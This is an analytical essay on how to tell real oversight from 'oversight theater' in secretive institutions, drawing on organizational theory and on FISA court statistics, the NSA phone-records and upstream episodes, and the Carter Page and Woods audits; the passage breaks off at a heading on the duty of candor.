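# Telling real oversight from oversight theater in secretive technical institutions

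## What overseers of secretive institutions do, and what makes oversight empty

Intelligence agencies do most of their work in secret, and the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) keep much of theirs secret too. The public cannot inspect that work, so it relies on an overseer, which is a court, committee, board, council or evaluator that checks the institution. In *When Should Secrets Stay Secret?*, a study of how American government holds its spies to account, Lester (2012) describes overseers as proxies for the public. They are needed because the agency knows what it is doing and outsiders do not. But an overseer of secret work has to keep the secrets as well. It meets mostly in private, and officials classify much of what it writes, so the public has to trust the overseer without seeing most of its work.

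In *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes what can go wrong when nobody outside is looking. Officials can hide unlawful acts, such as spying on political enemies, as well as poor policies and intelligence that is incompetent or wrong. Secrecy also spares them from having to defend a decision in public, even when they have done nothing they would be ashamed of.

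Overseers of secretive institutions face technical difficulty as well as secrecy. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks calls the combination a "double black box" when national security agencies use AI. The outer box is classification, and the inner one is the AI system, because its users, and generally even its programmers, cannot see how it reached a recommendation. A milder form of this problem existed before AI. In Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an extract from her 2025 book, Deeks writes that Congress has long struggled to understand technically complex programs even when its committees get access to them. She also recalls a case that did not involve AI, in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked, and so misdescribed them to the court that was relying on its account to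 rule on them.

### Four kinds of overseer

Today's system of American intelligence oversight dates from the scandals of the early 1970s. After leaks about illegal operations, the Senate set up a select committee under Frank Church in 1975, and the House ran a parallel inquiry under Otis Pike. The Church Committee, which published its final report in 1976, documented that the CIA had opened Americans' mail and that the FBI had run a covert campaign against Martin Luther King Jr. Former committee staff wrote in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Strengthening Intelligence Oversight* (2015) that the abuses were systematic, and that excessive secrecy and a lack of independent outside control had made them possible. The committee itself, as quoted by Lester, said intelligence activities had been "essentially exempted from the normal system of checks and balances".

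The reformers assumed that the president controlled the agencies, and they feared what a president might do with them. Rascoff (2016) explains in *Presidential Intelligence* that they therefore put the new checks in the other branches of government and in watchdogs inside the agencies. These watchdogs include inspectors general, who are investigators with a legal right to their department's files. Congress gave the CIA such an office in 1989. The checks were meant mainly to deter and detect illegality, and only secondarily to judge whether a lawful program was wise or worth its cost.

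The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, usually called the FISA court. Its federal judges meet in secret to rule on government requests to conduct surveillance for foreign intelligence. They can approve a request, require changes or refuse it. Since 2008, under Section 702 of the act, they have also approved yearly rules for the surveillance of foreigners abroad, but they do not rule on individual targets.

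The US Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976, and the House created its own in 1977. The law requires intelligence agencies to keep both committees informed, including about covert action. The committees can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and write the bills that authorize intelligence spending, but they cannot veto a particular operation.

Privacy boards date from the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks noted that the government was gaining new powers while no single office was responsible for protecting civil liberties. Congress responded by creating the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in 2004 and made it an independent agency in 2007. The board's five members review counterterrorism programs and have a right to see agency records, but their advice is not binding.

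Corporate ethics councils are the youngest of the four and the hardest to generalize about, since no statute defines them. Technology companies began setting them up in the 2010s, as employees and outside critics objected to some uses of AI. Axon, the maker of the Taser, formed one in 2018, and Google announced another in 2019. The company normally picks the members and writes the charter, so a council can do only what the company has agreed to, which in most cases is to offer advice.

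### Constraint and theater

Overseers differ widely in formal power, but formal power is a poor guide to their effect. Oversight is effective when it constrains the institution, meaning that the institution acts differently than it would have without the overseer. A court that approves nearly every request may still constrain officials if they drop or narrow the requests they expect it to refuse, while a board that publishes long reports may not change what the institution does. Oversight theater has the forms of checking, such as hearings, reports and approvals, but produces little or no constraint.

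The phrase "oversight theater" comes from *Oversight Theater and Secret Law* (2010) by Julian Sanchez, a writer on surveillance policy. *Oversight Theatre*, a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog The Dish, credited him the same day with coining it. Sanchez adapted "security theater", the security expert Bruce Schneier's term for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. He was describing watchdogs who lack a full picture of what they are supposed to oversee, as some of the lawmakers briefed on warrantless wiretapping under President George W. Bush did.

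Sanchez's main example is a safeguard that backfired. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records with an order from the FISA court. When Congress renewed the act in 2006, it added a requirement that one of three top FBI officials personally approve any request for certain sensitive records, including library, medical, tax and educational files. The Congressional Research Service described the change as an added protection, and the lawmakers who voted for it seem to have thought the same. They did not know that Justice Department lawyers had read the existing law as limiting Section 215 orders to what other federal privacy statutes allowed, such as the one that protects students' records. Once the new text mentioned those records by name, the lawyers decided that Section 215 now overrode the other statutes, so the change widened the FBI's access. Sanchez allows that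 some of the people who drafted the provision may have understood this, but he found no sign that Senator Patrick Leahy, one of the best-informed legislators on the subject, did.

Sanchez's use of the phrase depends on what the watchdogs know. The definition above is broader, since a well-informed overseer can also fail to change anything because they lack the time, power, or will.

### How checking turns into ceremony

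Calling oversight "theater" is sometimes an accusation of fraud, but not always. Deeks says that worrying about secret programs does not mean thinking officials are dishonest or incompetent; they have ordinary human biases, which secrecy can make worse. Three older bodies of work on organizations explain how oversight can become empty even when everyone involved behaves decently.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that much of an organization's formal structure (its offices, rules and stated procedures) exists because society expects it, rather than to coordinate work, as the standard theory held. They were explaining a gap that earlier researchers kept finding between this structure and what people did all day. An organization with the expected departments and procedures looks rational and responsible, and it gains legitimacy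 and money whether or not the procedures do anything. But rules adopted for this reason often fit the actual work badly, and enforcing them strictly would disrupt the work and put the misfit on record. So the organization keeps the rules while its staff do what the job seems to need. Meyer and Rowan call this separation of rules from practice decoupling. Inspection becomes a ceremony, since a real inspection would expose the gap.

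Meyer and Rowan argue that decoupling is most likely where outsiders cannot easily judge the output, which makes their argument directly relevant to secret technical work. Their examples include research and development units and government bureaucracies. They also say that outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments take part by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, because a stable relationship of trust is less trouble than inspection. Each side assumes the other is acting in good faith, and Meyer and Rowan write that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent".

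Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, reached a similar conclusion by studying auditors. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) traces the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of the rest of public life. Auditors in these places can seldom judge the work itself, so they examine the system the organization uses to control it, which leaves a paper trail. The organization then learns to produce that trail. An intelligence agency's compliance office, for example, might show that every analyst finished the training and logged a reason for every search. An overseer could accurately confirm all of this without anyone having asked whether the searches should have taken place. Power also noticed that when an audit fails, people rarely lose faith in auditing and usually ask for more of it.

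Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described how ceremonial compliance can become the standard itself, using the case of American employers and civil rights law. According to the notes to *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations, her 1992 article starts from the fact that the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. They responded with policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which Edelman called symbolic structures. Her later book, *Working Law* (2016), traces how judges came to defer to these structures and eventually treated having them as equivalent to obeying the law. An overseer may thus end up judging an institution by a test the institution wrote for itself.

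The three drew their evidence from schools, hospitals and employers, where an outraged parent or a dismissed worker can complain publicly, so applying their ideas to a secretive spy agency or AI laboratory is an inference. It seems reasonable, since secrecy makes output even harder to judge. Meyer and Rowan also take no position on whether decoupled organizations do their jobs worse overall, and suggest that shared good faith may get better work out of people than close control would. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's theory, argues that the managerial version of compliance is not always harmful. So an institution with ceremonial oversight may still be constrained, but its hearings and reports are weak evidence that it is.

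### Police patrols and fire alarms

There is a respectable argument that overseers who appear to be doing nothing are doing their job. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) divides the oversight Congress does into two types. In police-patrol oversight, Congress takes the initiative and examines a sample of an agency's activities to find and discourage violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain. Loch Johnson, an intelligence scholar who once worked for the Church Committee, quotes both definitions in the Wilson Center's *Governing in the Absence of Angels*. Patrols take a lot of work and mostly find nothing. Alarms take Congress little work, because the people with a grievance do the searching. A committee that holds few inspections may therefore have made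 a sensible choice to wait for complaints. The model is incomplete, since Congress also does a good deal of oversight that no complaint prompted, but it is a fair defense of an idle-looking committee in an area such as farm policy.

Oversight that relies on complaints and interest groups fails where the work is secret. People who do not know that an agency has read their messages cannot complain about it, and an interest group cannot examine a decision it has never heard of. The political scientist Amy Zegart told Henry Farrell in an interview that in other fields, information about agencies is unclassified, widely available and examined by interest groups, while intelligence oversight depends on briefings. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, most committees have watchdog groups, lobbyists, journalists and think tanks working alongside them, but the intelligence committees do most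 of their oversight out of public view and are the last line of defense. Secrecy also limits the free legal analysis that, as Sanchez points out, outside groups normally supply to legislators. He could find no civil liberties group that had spotted the problem with the Section 215 amendment.

Leakers still raise some alarms through the press, and whistleblowers through inspectors general or Congress. But Deeks notes that leaks are sporadic, can do damage and usually break the law, and that whistleblowers often suffer retaliation despite the statutes that forbid it. She puts more hope in technology companies, local governments and foreign allies. They learn some secrets because the government needs their help, and they can object without publishing anything. That works only as long as the government needs them. For most secret activity, overseers have to patrol for problems themselves, and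 whatever they miss is likely to stay hidden.

A patrol can fail in several ways, and each suggests something to check:

1. Measurement: compare what the institution did with what it would probably have done if the overseer had not existed.
2. Access: find out what the overseer can see, and whether it can see it without the institution choosing the material.
3. Capacity: ask whether the overseer has the staff, expertise, time and motive to use its access.
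4. Opposing argument: look for a person inside the secret proceeding whose job is to argue against the institution.
5. Publication: establish who decides how much of the overseer's findings the public may read.
6. Power to stop: see whether the overseer can forbid, suspend or delay an activity, or can only advise against it.
7. Tenure: find out who appoints and pays the overseer, and who can dismiss it for an unwelcome finding.

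## Define real constraint and measure it

Constraint is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the institution would have done without its overseer. Critics and defenders therefore use something they can count, which for a court is usually the share of requests it approves. The FISA court's record for 2025 shows why this is risky. Two government offices counted the same year and got very different results.

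### Two counts of one year

The Justice Department (2026) told Congress that it filed 254 final applications with the court in 2025 for electronic surveillance or physical searches. Of these, 250 sought electronic surveillance, and the court approved all 250, modifying eight. The department's letter also gives a count by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which starts from the government's proposals. Of 257 proposals, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, and denied 15 in part and three in full. The judges therefore changed or refused 39% of the proposals, even though they denied no final applications for electronic surveillance.

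The gap comes from a court rule that requires the government to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. In that time the court's staff and judges raise objections, and the government can rewrite the application or drop it. The Justice Department counts only the final version, so its total leaves out changes the court forced on a draft. The Administrative Office counts those changes as modifications, and it counts a denial when the government drops a draft after hearing that the judge would not grant it. The three full denials in 2025 equal the difference between 257 and 254, as expected if the government never filed final versions of those three applications.

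| | Justice Department, 2025 | Administrative Office, 2025 | Administrative Office, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the count | Final applications for electronic surveillance | Proposals for surveillance or searches | Proposals for surveillance or searches |
| Decided | 250 | 257 | 307 |
| Granted unchanged | 242 | 157 | 228 |
| Modified | 8 | 82 | 64 |
| Denied in part | Not given | 15 | 15 |
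| Denied in full | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Changed or refused | 3% | 39% | 26% |

The 39% is also an imprecise measure of the court's influence. Under the Administrative Office's definitions, a judge modifies an order by changing the description of a target, rewriting the rules that protect Americans' information, shortening the surveillance, or adding a reporting duty. The office does not publish how many modifications are of each kind, so the 82 could include many that required only some extra paperwork from the government. If a judge's questions lead the government to add facts to its application, the office does not count a modification, because the proposed order is unchanged. The court could therefore have affected more than 39% of requests, but the share it affected in a way that mattered could be much lower than 39%.

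The rise from 26% to 39% doesn't prove that the judges became stricter, because worse drafts from the government or harder cases would also raise the figure.

### The "rubber stamp" dispute

Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, said "the government can get virtually anything." The court denied 11 of about 33,900 government requests between 1979 and 2012, an approval rate of 99.97%, according to Turner in *The Secrets of the Secret Court* (2018). Turner accepts that one-sided results are common in ex parte proceedings, where the judge hears only one party, but finds a rate this lopsided worrying when people's privacy is at stake.

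Alston & Bird's *The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, by the privacy scholar Peter Swire, uses declassified opinions and letters to defend the court's oversight. In Swire's account, a staff attorney who works for the judiciary reads each draft application, calls the government with questions, and describes any weaknesses in a written analysis for the judge. The judge can demand more information or hold a hearing, and then indicates the likely ruling. Officials who expect to lose can amend or withdraw the application. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, told the Senate in 2013 that the well-known approval rate of over 99% did not account for this process. In a three-month tally that year, the court found that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters. In the second half of 2015, when the courts first published figures that included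 drafts, the court modified or rejected 17%.

These percentages do not form a trend. Walton's tally included changes to the information that the government supplied, which the Administrative Office leaves out.

Swire also argues that there are requests officials never make, because collecting the required signatures from senior officials is so much work that agencies bother only for valuable targets. This is plausible, and he has experience of the system, but the effort of applying would discourage trivial requests even if the judge approved everything. The evidence of back-and-forth is better because it involves judgment by the court, and it is enough to reject the claim that the judges simply sign what arrives. But it does not establish that they catch the problems that matter. The Justice Department's inspector general later found errors in all 29 applications in a sample, as reported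 in Axios' *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application* (2020).

### What a year without refusals is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a strong overseer refuses 1% of requests and a weak one refuses 0.1%, with each request independent of the others. The probability of no refusals in 250 requests is 0.99^250, or about 0.08, under the strong overseer and 0.999^250, or about 0.78, under the weak one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing 250 approvals in a row, be about 91% confident that the overseer is weak. On these assumptions, the critics are right that an unbroken run of approvals is decent evidence against the court.

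But the calculation assumes that officials send a strong overseer the same requests they would send a weak one. Suppose 2% of the requests officials want to make are bad. A strong overseer who catches half of the bad ones refuses 1% of all requests, while a weak overseer who catches one in twenty refuses 0.1%. If officials learn how strict the strong overseer is and stop sending nine out of ten of their bad requests, bad requests fall to about 0.2% of the total. The strong overseer still catches half of them, so the refusal rate drops to 0.1%. The probability of a year without refusals is then 0.78 for either overseer, so such a year should not change the view of someone who began at even odds.

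The two overseers still differ greatly in how many bad requests they approve. The weak one approves about five in 250 requests, while the strong one approves about one every four years.

None of this proves that the FISA court deters anyone. If its defenders explain every approval by deterrence, no approval rate could count against them, so they need other evidence. Records of abandoned drafts, internal memos about requests that officials decided against, or a comparison of requests before and after the overseer changed would help. A high refusal rate is also ambiguous, because the overseer may be strict or the applicants may be careless.

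### Better signs of constraint

The most convincing sign of real constraint is a decision that the institution changed to its own disadvantage. Swire describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), after rulings by the FISA court, deleted everything it had collected through its Upstream program before October 2011. Agencies do not usually delete intelligence just to appear accountable, so the deletion suggests that the court's oversight was real.

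Real constraint can also impose only a small burden. In February 2025 the court refused to approve a new category of Section 702 surveillance, aimed at the international drug trade. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence says the judges found that the plan generally met the law. But they wanted the NSA's and CIA's rules to spell out the stricter test for information about Americans, which must be necessary to a foreign intelligence purpose and not merely related to it. The government amended the rules, and the court approved them on April 9. The refusal was a real constraint, although it only delayed approval by seven weeks and required some redrafting.

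Who finds the violations also matters. If journalists and leakers keep finding them before the overseer does, the overseer is missing things that people with less access can see. Even an overseer that usually finds them first is only partly reassuring, because its record can't include violations that nobody found.

Time to correction is the period between the discovery of a violation and its end. Delay can start before the overseer hears of the problem. In 2022 the Justice Department's inspector general found that disagreements and poor communication between FBI lawyers and the department's National Security Division had substantially delayed the reporting of violations to the court (EPIC, *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes*, 2022).

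Repeat violations suggest that an earlier fix changed little in practice. But an overseer who starts looking harder will also find more violations, so comparing violation rates in similar samples is safer than comparing totals.

### A test: FBI searches for Americans

The government watches foreigners under Section 702, and some of them write to Americans, so it collects Americans' messages too. FBI staff can search the stored data for an American's name, telephone number or email address without a warrant. Officials call this a "U.S. person query". The rules require staff to have specific facts suggesting that the search will retrieve foreign intelligence. Until 2024, they could also search for evidence of a crime.

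The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that the National Security Division, whose lawyers audit the searches, began to see a rise in violations around 2016. Some staff misunderstood the rule, and a tool for running searches in batches turned single mistakes into large numbers of improper searches. In 2018 the FISA court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as staff were applying them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The court also objected that the FBI, unlike the other agencies with access to the data, did not require staff to record why they were searching for an American.

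The government appealed, and the review court upheld the ruling on record-keeping grounds, according to Lawfare. Officials then wrote the requirement into the FBI's procedures, and the court approved them in 2019. This is the clearest evidence of constraint in the episode, because the government fought the change before making it.

At first the FBI let staff choose their reason for a search from a drop-down menu, which looks a lot like the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. In September 2021 the court questioned whether a menu choice counted as a written statement of facts, and that fall the FBI made staff explain each search in their own words. The violations had continued in the meantime, and auditors found improper searches from 2020 and 2021 for people arrested during protests, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

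The government did well at finding these violations itself, although the credit belongs mainly to the Justice Department's auditors, whose reports the court relied on. It did badly on repeat violations until 2021. It was also slow to correct problems, taking about five years from the first signs of trouble to make the most important fixes.

The number of searches then fell steeply. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the figures for 2021 and 2022, and ODNI gives the later ones. Each counting year runs from December to November.

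| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Searches exclude Section 702 data unless staff opt in; lawyers must approve large batches; staff write out their reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior officials must approve searches for politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties for repeated negligence; lawyers must approve all batches; a system for searching many databases at once loses access to the data |
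| 2024 | 5,518 | Congress requires approval for nearly every search and bans most searches made only for evidence of a crime |
| 2025 | 7,413 | FBI disables a filter whose use it had not counted |

#### What caused the fall

Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told CyberScoop that the reforms in the law Congress passed in April 2024 had "a dramatic effect" (*The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain*, 2026). Critics of the law reply that many of its biggest changes wrote into statute what the FBI's director had already ordered. The dates partly support the critics, because the number of searches fell by 98% between 2021 and 2023, before the law existed. Much of that fall probably came from the new default setting, since some staff had been searching Section 702 data without knowing it. The FBI's own auditors were also reporting 96% compliance in 2023, according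 to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

The further 90% fall in 2024 is harder to attribute to one cause. The new law took effect that April, but 2024 was also the first full year under the restrictions the FBI adopted in the second half of 2023. World events are an unlikely cause, because over the same period the number of search terms for Americans at the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center rose from 3,755 to 7,845. Those agencies have different missions and count somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that something specific to the FBI brought its number down.

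The court's influence is clearest in the change of default. In April 2021, Attorney General Merrick Garland cited a critical FISA court opinion when he ordered the FBI to fix its systemic errors, and the FBI changed the default that summer at the direction of department leaders. Congress, the court and the Justice Department all pressed the FBI to change, and we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

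The number of searches can also fall because staff stop running proper ones. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they were very worried that staff were no longer running searches they should run, and might miss threats. That is still constraint by the definition used here, but it may be harmful. The violation rate better measures whether staff follow the rules. In the year after the 2024 law, the department's auditors reviewed about 9,089 searches for Americans and found 127 violations. Many were typing errors or missing approvals, and the staff member lacked enough facts to justify the search in only 18 cases. The inspector general relied on the auditors' judgments and warned that one year was too short to show that the improvement would last.

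#### What the FBI counted

The official totals count each search term once, however often staff use it, so they are lower than the number of searches. They can also be too high, because if one term in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. A change in counting method also complicates comparisons over time. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* calculates a fall of 97.5% from more than 200,000, but that figure includes duplicates and the later ones do not. Without duplicates, the 2022 figure is 119,383.

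Their main objection, a more serious one, concerns a filter in the FBI's main search system that the National Security Division learned of in August 2024. After calling up a foreign target's communications, staff could pick a person from a list of everyone who had been in contact with the target and read that person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it did not count these uses, and staff probably did not get approval or record a reason. The FBI disabled the filter in early 2025. The division told the court that it had no data to check the earlier uses. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center considers it quite clear that these were searches under the law. Gerstell thinks most would have complied anyway, since they drew on results that staff had already obtained properly, but he concedes that nobody has the data.

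The true totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown, and earlier ones may be incomplete, but that does not mean the fall was an illusion. The filter could explain the 2024 drop only if staff used it far more than they had in 2023, perhaps to avoid the new approvals. In that case, the official count should have jumped once the filter was gone. It rose by about 1,900 in 2025, and the share of searches that returned any Section 702 data fell from 38% to 28%, as The Record reported, so roughly 2,100 searches returned data in each year. ODNI describes the increase as slight. It was 34%, but the count remained far below the earlier 57,094.

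The agencies may have had other filters that nobody was counting, which would weaken this inference. In 2026 the FISA court ruled that using such a filter to look for information about Americans counts as a search. The ruling requires the agencies to rebuild their filter tools, according to The American Prospect (2026), though the opinion was still classified in May. CyberScoop reported in April that the administration planned to appeal. If the government loses and has to rebuild the tools, the court will have forced another change that the agencies resisted.

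## Check what the overseer can see for itself

The FISA court could not have found the FBI's uncounted filter by itself. Its judges have no investigators, so they rely on the government for the facts they rule on and for answers to their questions. An inspector general's staff can open the files and compare them with what officials told the judges.

Judges in ordinary criminal cases also approve wiretaps based on a sworn account from investigators, but the defendant may later challenge that account in court. People under FISA surveillance have generally had no such chance, according to the *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. An error in a FISA application can therefore stay hidden unless someone inside the government looks for it.

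The court's work has also become harder to do from documents alone. Until 2001 it mostly ruled on individual targets and issued more than 14,000 orders (Donohue, 2021, *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*). Whether an agency follows the rules for a whole program depends on what its software and analysts do every day.

### The phone records

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the NSA collect Americans' call records in bulk under Section 215, the business-records power. The records showed who had called whom, and nearly all of them concerned people nobody was investigating. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in a 2009 order for the court that that alone would ordinarily be reason enough to refuse. The court had agreed because officials swore that the program was vital and promised strict limits on using the data. Analysts could search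 it only with a telephone number they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" was linked to terrorism.

The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and every day it compared the list with the incoming records. In August 2006 it told the court that the list held 3,980 numbers and that all the foreign ones had met the standard. It repeated much the same description in every later report up to December 2008. In fact, most of the numbers had not met the standard. In January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (about 11%) had met it. The NSA's own later review gives the same count.

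The government reported the problem itself, in a notice dated January 15, 2009, more than two and a half years after the program began. It explained that some staff thought the limits applied only to "archived" data, a reading that Walton said "strains credulity". An NSA lawyer had drafted the false description and asked colleagues to make sure everything in the draft was true, but none of them corrected it. At a hearing in August 2006, a judge asked the NSA's witness to affirm that the report was accurate, but a judge could do little more to check it from the bench.

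Probably no witness could have given a reliable answer. The NSA itself said that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. Walton concluded that "no one inside or outside of the NSA" could say with adequate certainty whether the agency was complying.

There were other violations. In April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without knowing they were searching those records. The NSA retrained them and changed the software, but two analysts later searched with another 280 unapproved numbers. In February 2009, NSA staff discovered that a second automated tool had been using unapproved numbers since 2006.

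The U.S. government (2009) admitted that its descriptions had been inaccurate but asked the court to leave its order alone. On March 2 Walton let the NSA keep collecting the records but barred it from searching them for intelligence without the court's approval, except when there was an imminent threat to life. He wrote that the court had to "rely heavily on the government" to monitor a program of this size, and that it no longer had the confidence to do so. The court might have imposed this severe restriction in 2006 if it had been able to see the list.

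Violations continued under the new order. In April the NSA found that analysts were still breaking the rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, an archive of court records. Homan and Kincaid (2014) describe more mishandling that the agency reported in September. Donohue notes that the NSA once sent search results to an email list of 189 analysts, only 53 of whom had the required training.

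### The bundled messages

Section 702 forbids the government from intentionally collecting a message when it knows that the sender and all the recipients are in the United States. When the court first approved the program's rules in 2008, it understood that the NSA collected separate messages to, from or about a foreign target, and that collecting a purely domestic message was only "theoretically possible".

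On May 2, 2011, the government sent the court a letter of "clarification", which disclosed that upstream, the part of the program that intercepts internet traffic in transit, was collecting whole "transactions". A transaction can be a single message or a bundle of many, as when a webmail service loads a user's inbox. If a target's address appeared anywhere in a bundle, the NSA got all of it, including messages that had nothing to do with the target. The NSA had been collecting transactions this way since before the court's first approval.

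Judge John Bates wrote in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2011) that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program for the third time in less than three years. Besides the phone records program, the NSA ran one that collected data about internet messages. It had exceeded the court's limits on that program since 2004 and noticed only when it finished a full review in August 2009.

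Over the next five months the court sent written questions, met senior Justice Department officials and held a hearing. To address its concerns, NSA staff read a random sample of 50,440 transactions from the roughly 13.25 million that Upstream had collected in the first half of 2011. Of the 5,081 bundles in the sample, ten included a purely domestic message, and the staff could not tell whether another 224 did. The NSA estimated that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 such bundles a year. The range is wide because the estimate is based on only ten cases.

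The NSA had not checked the single messages for domestic ones. When the court asked about them, the agency gave no estimate but said that domestic messages should be no more common among them than among the bundles. The court therefore applied the bundles' rate, 10 in 5,081 or 0.197%, to the roughly 11.9 million single messages and got about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or 46,000 a year. These figures are upper limits if the NSA was right about the rate. The court had even less evidence for estimating how many other messages involved Americans, because NSA staff stopped analyzing a message once they found that one party was abroad.

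On October 3, 2011, Bates found the NSA's rules for handling the bundles deficient under both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and refused to approve them. The government rewrote the rules, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the new version. These rulings also led the NSA to delete its older Upstream data.

The episode shows that judges can learn a lot without investigators once they know what to ask. But for more than two years, these judges did not know what to ask. Even afterward, the NSA drew the sample, read the messages and decided what to record about them.

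### The Carter Page applications

The FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, concerned one man, so the judges had far fewer facts to consider than in a bulk program. The court approved the first application in October 2016 and renewals in January, April and June 2017. Each time, officials told the court there was probable cause to believe Page was acting as an agent of a foreign power.

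The applications relied partly on reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. They overstated his reliability by implying that prosecutors had considered his earlier reports reliable enough to use in court. FBI procedures required showing this description to the agent who handled Steele, but nobody did, and the agent later said he would not have approved it. Steele's main source also contradicted him on several critical issues in interviews with the FBI, but the FBI kept citing Steele in later renewals.

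The judges could not have learned any of this from the applications. DOJ OIG (2019) examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. The inspector general, Michael Horowitz, published the results in December 2019, more than three years after the first approval and two years after the last order expired. His staff found seven significant errors or omissions in the first application. The FBI repeated all seven in the renewals and added ten more (Orpett and Wittes, 2021, *The FBI’s FISA Mess*). Horowitz's staff found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the surveillance.

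The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court said in its *Order Regarding Handling and Disposition of Information* (2020) that it had learned of the misstatements "thanks in large part" to the inspector general. The Justice Department conceded that two of the renewals had lacked probable cause and were therefore invalid. The court ordered the government to draw up a plan for preventing similar errors and appointed an amicus to help assess it.

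### The audit of 29 other applications

Page's case might have been unusual, so Horowitz's office examined others. In 2001, after the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications, the FBI adopted the "Woods Procedures," which require the agent on a case to keep a file with a document supporting every fact in the application. The agent and a supervisor sign a form confirming that the file is complete.

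In early 2020 auditors visited eight FBI field offices and chose 29 of the more than 700 applications to surveil Americans that those offices had submitted over five years. Horowitz (2020) explains in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* that they compared the facts in each application with the documents in its file. They did not look for support elsewhere, or for relevant facts that the application had left out. They picked the sample by judgment, not at random, so the results do not give an error rate for the whole FBI.

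The FBI could not find four of the 29 files and did not know whether three of them had ever existed. The other 25 all had problems, averaging about 20 per application. Four days after Horowitz sent his memorandum, the court ordered the government to work out how serious the errors were. FBI lawyers rechecked the applications, and the Justice Department reported 209 errors in 27 of them. It judged four errors material, meaning relevant to whether there was probable cause.

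| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 4 | Reported a target's support for an organization but not that the target was trying to provoke the police |
| Differs from the source document | 93 | Had a target returning from a country on the wrong continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | Gave November 2015 for a review that took place in July |
| Typing error | 38 | Quoted "will be ready" in place of "I'll be ready" |
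| No supporting document | 17 | Said an informant had heard something from the target's relative |
| Wrong source | 15 | Credited social media with information from an informant |

In another 209 cases the FBI had a suitable supporting document but had not put it in the file. The FBI also inventoried its files for more than 7,000 applications, and DOJ OIG found that at least 183 of those files, or about 2.6%, were missing or incomplete.

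The Justice Department replied that none of the errors had affected the court's findings of probable cause. The FBI pointed out that reviewers had flagged only 64 of the roughly 2,651 factual statements in the first 14 applications. Orpett and Wittes largely accept this defense. They think the audit revealed a lot of sloppiness but did not show that the FBI was regularly misleading the court the way it had over Page.

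That is a fair reading of the errors in the table, but the audit could not have caught the most serious kind of failure in the Page case, because checking whether each statement has support does not reveal that an agent left out a fact that undercuts the application. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds ‘material errors or omissions’ in 2019 FISA applications* reports that later Justice Department reviews did find such problems in two applications. The department's National Security Division both files the applications and decides which errors in them are material. It may have been right that the wrong continent did not matter in that case, but outsiders have to trust its judgment.

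The FBI and the National Security Division had run their own accuracy reviews for years. They told field offices in advance which applications they would examine and gave the offices time to gather the documents. Emptywheel's *Cross Filings NSD Figures Out How Woods Procedures Are Supposed to Work* (2020) points out that an office that followed the procedures would already have the documents in its file.

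These reviews still found about 390 problems in 42 applications, or nine per application, compared with 209 errors in the auditors' sample, or seven per application. The counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that advance notice hid the state of the files more than it hid factual errors. The division has since told the court that it plans to stop giving notice for its regular reviews.

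Unlike the judges, the inspector general had no power to stop any of the Page applications. But the inspector general's staff could read the FBI's files and question its agents, so they found what the judges had missed. They did this long after the surveillance had ended, and the government accounted for the errors in the 29 applications only after the court ordered it to. The two bodies therefore achieved more together than either could have alone.

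### The duty of candor

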